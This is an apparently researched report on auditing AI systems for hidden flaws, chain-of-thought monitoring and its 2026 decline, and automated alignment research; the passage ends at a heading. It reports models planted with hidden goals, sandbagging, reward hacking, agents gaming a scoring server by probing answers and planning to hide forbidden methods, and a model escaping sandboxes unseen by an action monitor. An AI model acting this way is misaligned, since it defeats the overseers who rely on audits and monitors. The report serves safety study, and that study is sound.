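Each pattern d is a feature, f is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero at any one time. Researchers work out what a feature means by looking at the texts on which it is strong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a model secretly trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The strong features included AI governance and criticism of government, so an AI investigator asked the model about AI policy. The investigator identified the bias in 8 of 16 attempts with the features, compared with 1 of 16 without them.

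Tracing a circuit means following how features affect one another between the prompt and the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a Claude model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Such an intervention is stronger evidence than a probe's score because it shows that the model uses the feature to reach its answer.

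All these methods capture only part of what a model computes. The autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly, and any concept in the part it misses stays hidden. Its output is also too long and noisy to use in full, so Sheshadri and colleagues took activations from a single layer on 50 generic prompts, kept the 50 strongest features at each token, and discarded places where those features did not fit a common theme. A model that misbehaves only on one rare topic might show nothing unusual on those prompts. Circuit tracing also misses much of the computation, even on short prompts.

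Probes have a further problem on work that people cannot judge, because researchers can train them only on deception they recognise. Like ARC's human simulator, a probe may learn to track what people would disbelieve instead of what the model represents as false.

### Auditing games

Researchers test these tools with auditing games. One team gives a model a hidden flaw, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the flaw was an objective of exploiting errors in reward models. Three of four teams found it. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt it. The extra access helped, but it's unclear how much interpretability contributed, because the training data also contained clues.

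People can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to one country's interests, using two methods for each, and trained the models in two ways not to confess. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. This rule is generous because a real auditor would not know which guess to believe.

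The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it had only a chat interface. The three best tools had a second model generate many varied prompts, without looking inside the model being audited, and raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Five interpretability tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four points on the models with the strongest training against confession. One of these tools, honesty steering, shifts a model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers. It hurt performance overall, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

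Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence and the agent missed it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

Later tools have done better on some of these models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved steering tool found the flaw 83–91% of the time, compared with 42–44% without steering. But these models were trained on documents describing their flaw, and Sheshadri and colleagues had found such models easier to audit than those trained on examples of the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that its method worked on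 all seven models tried. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed the planted behaviour more than half the time on suitable prompts, and much more often than an ordinary model did. This made the test cleaner but excluded models with rarer or fainter flaws.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute gave auditors five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some capability tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging, and the other three were harmless, which made the auditors' task harder. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. In a second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models, but they classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than random guessing would average.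 Deception probes had correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms.

The auditors were better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

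*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well these results carry over to flaws that arise by accident. A planted flaw may be easier to find because researchers usually add it with brief, narrow training, which changes a small and recognisable part of the model's activations. A flaw that develops over months of ordinary training could be spread much more widely. Investigators in a game also know that there is probably a flaw to find. However, Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbaggers may have been unusually hard to catch, because the red team trained the models directly to underperform and they did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that chose to sandbag might leave written reasoning that reveals it, though it might also adapt to the auditors.

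*Pando* (2026) points out that investigators can often get a secret out of a model by questioning it, in which case their success shows little about interpretability. Researchers can also tell a convincing story about a model's internals that doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour. A developer should therefore report how much better its auditors predict a model's behaviour with access to the internals than without.

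### What written reasoning reveals

A chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes as it works towards an answer. Another model, the monitor, can read it for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invest in this method, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could easily destroy it.

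Written reasoning is informative for two reasons. A model can do only limited computation before it produces the next token, so on a long problem it may have to use the text as working memory. Models also tend to write down their thoughts when they don't need to. The second reason is less dependable. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that training models to reason in the style of a persona made them volunteer less information, although nobody had trained them to conceal anything. Hidden side tasks that required a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor.

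Reading a model's reasoning can make monitors much better at catching misbehavior. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), monitors tried to catch models secretly carrying out side tasks. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR saw only summaries of its reasoning, or because the monitors usually caught it without them. After a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

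*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, write it in language people can read, and write what it actually computed, which it fails to do if, for example, it decides first and writes a justification afterwards. The monitor must catch the harmful behaviour, and do so better than a monitor that sees only the model's actions. Davies and Bearman also propose five indicators for tracking these conditions, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each left out at least one.

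Monitoring can also fail when the model needs to write its reasoning down. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes which steps a model took from why it gave its answer. A model that recommends a supplier might have to write out a long comparison of prices and delivery times, but it would not have to write that it favours one supplier, because that preference takes no working out. Written reasoning is therefore more likely to reveal a complicated plan than a simple bias.

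### The decline in monitorability during 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, and called this good news for monitoring. In September, it released GPT-6 Astra and reported in the system card "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Google DeepMind said that its Gemini 4 Argon was also harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative.

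The UK institute had predicted something like this in May. After interviewing 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that much of present oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode. By December, the institute had test results, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

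*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, reports the institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. The institute also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

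In another test, the institute told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations. These results suggest that a developer can't rely on watching actions alone if written reasoning becomes less useful.

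OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a November study by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, helps explain the trend. The researchers measured how well models reason without writing and how well they can control their written reasoning. Models with better pretraining, as measured by lower perplexity, reasoned better without writing, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control over written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

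If they are right, the decline is a by-product of the progress that companies are competing to make. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) found that the length of the tasks models can do without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year. At that rate, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take almost three years. The two studies used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the institute's statement that some changes came faster than expected. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) calls on every leading company to publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning.

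Astra also led to an argument about whether OpenAI could have avoided the decline. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributed it to greater capability rather than to the model's architecture or direct training pressure on its reasoning. The critic replied that this would be extremely bad news if true. A company can reverse a bad design decision, but it is unlikely to make its models less capable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI reported this change but still released the model.

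### Why training against a detector can spoil it

If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe gives it a high score for deception, the model can lower its score by becoming honest or by representing deception in a way the probe doesn't recognise. Both reduce the penalty equally, so training may produce a deceptive model that the probe no longer detects. Penalising the content of a model's written reasoning can likewise remove signs of deception from the reasoning without making the model honest.

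Even if the detector is kept out of the training software, a developer can select for models that don't trigger it by retraining repeatedly and keeping the first version that raises no alarm. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists less obvious ways that training can put pressure on a model's reasoning. The reasoning may accidentally reach the system that grades the answers, or pressure on the answers may change the reasoning because the same model writes both. A careful developer would keep some detectors solely for final tests and record how often it used them to choose between models.

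Some kinds of training may make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe rewarding a model when its reasoning C carries information about its own output Y. They measure this by mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If four outputs are equally likely beforehand and the reasoning narrows them to two equally likely ones, it supplies one bit of information. The method needs no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. But reasoning can predict an output perfectly and still leave out the motive for it, so the method does not solve the problem of the biased supplier recommendation.

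### How much a safety plan can rest on this evidence

Interpretability and reasoning monitoring are most useful against kinds of misalignment that developers already know about. A developer worried about falsified test results can plant some and measure how many a probe and a reasoning monitor catch. This works even when reviewers can't spot the falsification in the finished work. The plan should give both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

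Ruling out unknown kinds is much harder. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden objective, and its auditors never raise false alarms. If they would find such an objective 87% of the time, about the rate the best tool achieved on the easiest models in *AuditBench*, a clean audit lowers the chance to just over 1%. If they would find it 22% of the time, the average on the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the true one for an objective that arose naturally in a superhuman system, or whether the true rate is lower than both.

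Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a more ambitious goal in an April 2025 essay. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied the following month that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. He argued that researchers cannot show that their tools have missed nothing, but that it is worth having as one layer of defence among several. The results of 2026 support Nanda so far. Jordan Taylor, who led the UK institute's studies, is moderately positive about the present. He personally thinks overseers can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave, either by monitoring their reasoning or because the systems admit it.

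Developers already use this evidence as part of a wider argument, as Anthropic does in its Risk Report. How much each monitoring layer adds depends on how often it catches what the others miss. If a probe and a reasoning monitor each miss 20% of harmful actions, together they miss 4% if their misses are unrelated, but the second adds nothing if they miss the same actions. A developer can measure this overlap on planted cases, and should repeat the measurement for each new model, because the reasoning monitor may stop helping if a model writes down less of its reasoning. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases but expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring, so it needs to state in its plan what will replace that reasoning and how well the replacement works.

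## Automated alignment research and its results so far

A developer that does not know what will replace written reasoning, or how to make debate work on questions about alignment, can plan to have AI systems find out. In this approach, called automated alignment research, the developer starts with an AI system whose research people can still check and uses it to help align a more capable system.

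### The steps of the programme

Bowkis and colleagues set out a version of the programme that draws on several earlier proposals. The developer starts with an AI researcher, Agent 0, that can write code, run experiments, design tests and look for weaknesses in other models. It must first confirm that Agent 0 is not scheming, because a scheming researcher could sabotage everything that follows. Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on ways to align Agent 1, a somewhat more capable model, and gather evidence about whether they have succeeded. From that evidence the developer estimates, with N equal to 0 in this first round,

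P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

This estimate has to be high enough to justify going ahead, and it has to be calibrated, meaning that about 99 in 100 models given an estimate of 99% are not scheming. If the developer is satisfied, it deploys Agent 1, which joins the research on Agent 2. The developer must also judge whether people will be able to assess Agent 1's research well enough to reach a sound estimate for Agent 2. The hope is that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, Agent N will always be able to do the research that Agent N+1 requires.

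People hand over more of the work as the agents improve. Early on, agents try to raise scores on alignment tests, build new test environments and monitor other models, while people choose the tests and interpret the results. Later, agents come up with new lines of research and new measures of success, and people act more like a funding body, reading results and allocating resources. Bowkis and colleagues give weak-to-strong generalisation as an example of an idea that agents might come up with at this stage. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, they take primary responsibility for the research.

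### From Leike's proposal to OpenAI's 2028 target

Jan Leike argued for this approach in 2022, when he led alignment work at OpenAI. He accepted that nobody had an alignment method that would keep working however capable models became, but he thought developers needed only a system that was better than people at alignment research. Such a system could be narrower than a general superintelligence, and so probably easier to align. He expected that people could evaluate much of its research because judging research is usually easier than producing it. He also conceded that the least capable model that could help might already be dangerous if misaligned.

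OpenAI's Superalignment team adopted the idea in 2023. It aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it on a vast amount of computing power to align superintelligence. Leike has since continued this work at Anthropic.

OpenAI now has a broader goal. It wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would work under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment, so the system meant to help solve alignment would also help make models more capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI systems that fully automate their own improvement and stay aligned,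 and that it cannot assume safety research will keep pace.

### Agents that improve weak-to-strong training

Anthropic tested an early stage of the programme in an experiment that the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in April. Wen and colleagues, including Leike, asked Claude agents to find better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. They measured success by performance gap recovered (PGR), where a score of 1 means the strong model performs as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

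The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Their task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers set the human baseline, a score of 0.23, by tuning existing methods. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each in its own sandbox. They proposed ideas, trained models, shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. Within five days, after 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

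Some of the agents' ideas were simple. One method compared each weak label with the strong model's prediction, estimated how likely the label was to be wrong, and trained on the corrected labels, scoring 0.78. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the way the strong model already grouped the texts, and scored 0.75. The researchers had expected several of the successful directions to fail. They got better results when they gave each agent a different vague direction. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches.

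The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and so tune their methods to the test questions. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others worked out the correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and resubmitting. If the score rose, the new prediction was right. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours.

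Results on new tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers took two ideas from the chat task and applied them to checking mathematical answers and computer programs, adjusting settings but not the methods. The best idea worked on both. The other relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, and it worked on mathematics but failed on programs, where those guesses were much worse. The team also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

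People could still follow this research. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, as Leike predicted in 2022. They don't expect the methods to stay this easy to follow if developers reward agents only for results.

### Agents that reduce ten known failures

The second experiment, from August 2026, was closer to ordinary alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents retrain small open models to fix one kind of bad behaviour at a time. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks for each behaviour. The researchers then tested the results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

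| Failure | What the model does | What the unseen benchmark covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user | False premises, with repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | An unfamiliar family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | Agents that use tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action for needless advantage | New games from a benchmark used in the search |
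| Deception | Says under pressure what it knows to be false | Different incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | A regulation left out of the search |
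| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | Choices between reward and ethics in text games |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

Each run began with four agents surveying the published research. Five more agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the scores so far, then chose a method. It had to describe the method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. A monitoring model checked the code against the paper and against the rules, which prohibited using benchmark data or training the model on answers from Claude or any larger model. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored it. The agent then posted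 its result for the others and started again.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to perfection that the new training covered:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined results across benchmarks using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method scores zero overall if the model does no better than before on at least one benchmark.

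Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on the unseen benchmark. The tests for power seeking and privacy were less demanding than the others because they used held-back parts of benchmarks the agents had already worked on. Chen and colleagues also tested the retrained models with Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. The retrained models did better on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over well.

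The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The original models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, so the larger ones were still small. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, as scored by Petri.

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But the tests were small, and a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before the damage counted as clear. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

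### The comparison with human researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen's team implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

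The human researchers had a serious disadvantage because they could not see how their idea scored and then improve it. The agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, each scored with some random error. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was. The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which human result is used for comparison. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%. Anthropic and Chen et al. both decline to treat the comparison as a direct contest. They see the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods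 at about $4 an hour, and people refine what the agents find.

The best human and AI ideas for reducing deception were very similar. Both involved training the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. A model trained this way might learn to contradict whatever the user says, so the AI agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement planted in the prompt was true. The model had to correct the false statements and accept the true ones.

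Agents generally improved published techniques instead of inventing new ones. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one. The human ideas made no clear difference, but the agents had read the same survey of human research in both cases.

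Cheating was less common than in the weak-to-strong experiment, or at least less successful. A monitor that read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. In a few others, agents planned how to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer. One lucky rerun ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, but none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported involved cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning.

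### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of this work a capable model repaired much weaker ones, but the programme needs weaker models to repair more capable ones. Chen and colleagues therefore also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to repair. This was a slightly more capable model that had received some initial alignment training but little of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet could only write training data, and had to reduce all ten failures at once without making any of them significantly worse.

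It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

This is the closest result so far to Agent N aligning Agent N+1, and the small amount of data makes it more striking. But the two models were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index that combines many capability tests. Petri both guided Sonnet's search and produced the final score, so the result lacks the independent check that the unseen benchmarks gave the small models. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a production model would normally go through.

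### Why a benchmark made the research possible

Both experiments used numerical scores to measure whether an idea worked. Wen and colleagues had correct labels for the chat task, and Chen and colleagues had public benchmarks, so the agents could try hundreds of ideas without waiting for a person to judge each one. Chen and colleagues also think this is one reason the work was comparatively safe to automate, since an agent's persuasive but mistaken argument could not improve a failed method's score.

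They limit their conclusions to well-characterised failures, which people have already recognised, defined and learned to measure. The results may not extend to open-ended research on hard-to-supervise tasks. People chose the ten failures and inspected examples from every benchmark by hand before using it. If a failure is new, or too rare in current models for anyone to have built a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. The ten included deception and power seeking but not the related failure of scheming, which the programme must rule out at every step.

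Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Their agents got an answer after half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and a researcher might need many such runs to measure them. Wen and colleagues conclude from their results that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work on without gaming them.

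### How much research OpenAI's agents complete unaided

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November estimates of how often agents completed, without human intervention, tasks that researchers had delegated to them in their ordinary research work. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

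Success depended heavily on the task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote code for running finished models and serving them to users. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement could come from its researchers learning which tasks to give to agents.

The rates also exclude work that researchers kept for themselves. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. Its success rates at that time were calculated by an earlier method and covered only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days measures how long the agents ran rather than what they achieved, though Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described them as producing more than three days of research output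 for each day of human work.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers at the company still complain about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce key insights into pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That is capability research, and the published success rates do not show how well the agents do on alignment research. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77% between January and September, but this is a rough measure of where researchers directed their effort, and OpenAI links the growth to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident.

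## When “AI will help” counts as an answer

The agents in Anthropic's experiments reduced failures that people had already defined and could score. A developer that expects future AI to solve alignment needs much more, because somebody must also decide what all the results imply about a model that nobody can safely test. Whether this expectation is a method depends on who decides and whether anyone could tell if the decision was wrong.

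### The case for relying on AI

Automating alignment research is attractive mainly because people need to judge only the first AI researcher without help, while they can still follow most of its work. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (February 2025) that human researchers should aim to replace themselves safely and leave aligning superintelligence to their replacements.

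AI systems could also supply far more labour than people can. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that thousands of people now work on frontier AI research and development, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), thinks it very important to direct such labour at alignment, because otherwise people would have to solve the problem unaided in the time available, or hold back AI development until they had.

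Carlsmith would start with empirical work, such as experiments and interpretability, which people can evaluate much as they evaluate other science. Conceptual work, such as reasoning about how a superhuman system might fail, is harder to check. He hopes that automated experiments will lead to better ways of checking it. He would also have people examine both the research and how the AI system produced it. He writes that the effort could fail if people can't evaluate the work, the systems sabotage it, or developers don't give it enough time and resources.

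AI systems might also earn trust the way people do. A patient who knows no medicine can reasonably rely on a surgeon who has passed exams, has a good record and works among colleagues who would notice incompetence. A developer can examine a model more thoroughly than a hospital can examine a surgeon, by asking the same model thousands of past questions with known answers, then changing a detail and asking again. Ryan Greenblatt has described the aim as AI systems trustworthy enough to defer to. But people would most need to defer on tasks that are hard to check, and he says current models oversell their work most on those tasks.

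A good record is also evidence about one particular model. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research, which studies scheming, says it has given tests of current models lower priority because such tests cannot show what the next generation will do. Small steps between generations make a surprise less likely, but the developer still needs evidence about each new model.

### Research that passes review and is still wrong

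Bowkis and colleagues argue against this plan because they worry that a developer could fail to align the next model and believe it has succeeded. They set aside the case where people and agents know they have failed to find a way to align it, since the developer could then stop. Their argument doesn't assume that any AI system is scheming.

This could happen because even routine alignment research involves judgement. An agent that probes a model for weaknesses has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a setting where they might appear, interpret what the model does and decide what to report. People then have to judge whether the tests covered enough situations, and whether a model that scores better is better aligned or has only learned to pass the test. If their judgement is systematically flawed, agents trained on their ratings will learn the same flaws, and the reviewers will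 tend to approve the results.

Many errors are still easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic and OpenAI for impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise a false claim of success because they knew the task was impossible, but they would not know the answer in advance when judging a claim that a new model is safe.

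Human researchers make undetected mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find. One is optimisation pressure. Training an agent to win reviewers' approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so a clean-looking report becomes weaker evidence that the work is correct.

Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would rarely make. For example, an agent might put its test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and tip off the model being tested. That mistake is easy to fix once somebody sees it. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so details that no reviewer would think to check could also reveal a test.

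Another reason is that copies of one model share their weights, training and data, so they may all have blind spots that researchers from different laboratories would not all have. Agents also produce a great deal of research, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry and makes it harder to see how one result depends on another. Finally, reviewers can't find the error in an argument they can't follow, and an argument about superintelligence might rest on concepts that people do not have, or on patterns that an AI system has learned from vast amounts of data.

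Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Optimisation pressure has the best evidence, since Wen and colleagues measured something like it when training made models more persuasive without making them more correct. A developer can ask for fewer papers, and can use models from different companies to make shared blind spots less likely, although those models will have learned from much of the same text. There is no comparable remedy for arguments that people cannot follow. Strange mistakes might be easier to notice in some cases, because reviewers do not make them themselves.

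The problem could get worse when agents start designing the measures of success as well as optimizing for them. In the experiments so far, people chose the measures. If an agent invents a flawed measure of honesty and reviewers accept it, every later project that optimizes for that measure will inherit the flaw.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Careful papers can still add up to an overconfident conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that has written ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. The example has no figures, but a simple calculation illustrates how much the shared theory could matter.

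Suppose that before reading the papers, the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the successor is scheming. Each paper has a 0.8 chance of a favourable result if the model is not scheming and a 0.4 chance if it is. All ten papers come out favourable. If they are independent evidence, the chance of scheming falls to

0.4¹⁰ / (0.4¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰) = 1/1,025 ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, whether or not the model is scheming. If it is false, the experiments can't detect scheming, and each paper has a 0.8 chance of a favourable result either way. The probabilities of ten favourable papers are then

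if the model is scheming: 0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0216

if it is not: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.1074

and the chance of scheming, given ten favourable papers, is

0.0216 / (0.0216 + 0.1074) ≈ 17%

A developer that treated the papers as independent would therefore estimate the risk of scheming at one in a thousand when it should estimate about one in six. The risk would rise to about 41% if a false theory made favourable results certain instead of 80% likely.

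More papers of the same kind would hardly help. In the 17% case, the first five papers would lower the chance of scheming to about 18%, and a thousand would still leave it at about 17%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the theory is false. Testing the theory would help much more. If the developer could cut the chance that it is false from 20% to 2%, the original ten papers would leave about a 2% chance of scheming. Splitting the ten papers equally between two unrelated theories, each with a 20% chance of being false, would leave about 5%. A developer with millions of automated researchers might therefore gain more from having them work in different ways than from having so many.

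In practice, nobody would know the 20% figure, and the developer might not know that the papers shared an assumption. Some dependencies are obvious, as when two papers use the same interpretability tool, but others appear only when several papers are considered together. Dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, for example, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once. Safety engineers use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues think such techniques may help, though a network can include only the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

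The developer could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead run a small number of new studies designed to capture what a large body of research had found. The developer would score these studies by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would have much less to read, but studies that scored well could still reproduce a mistaken assumption from the original research. Readers would have to look for such assumptions as well as confirm that the studies captured the research accurately.

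### Why later research may not correct the mistake

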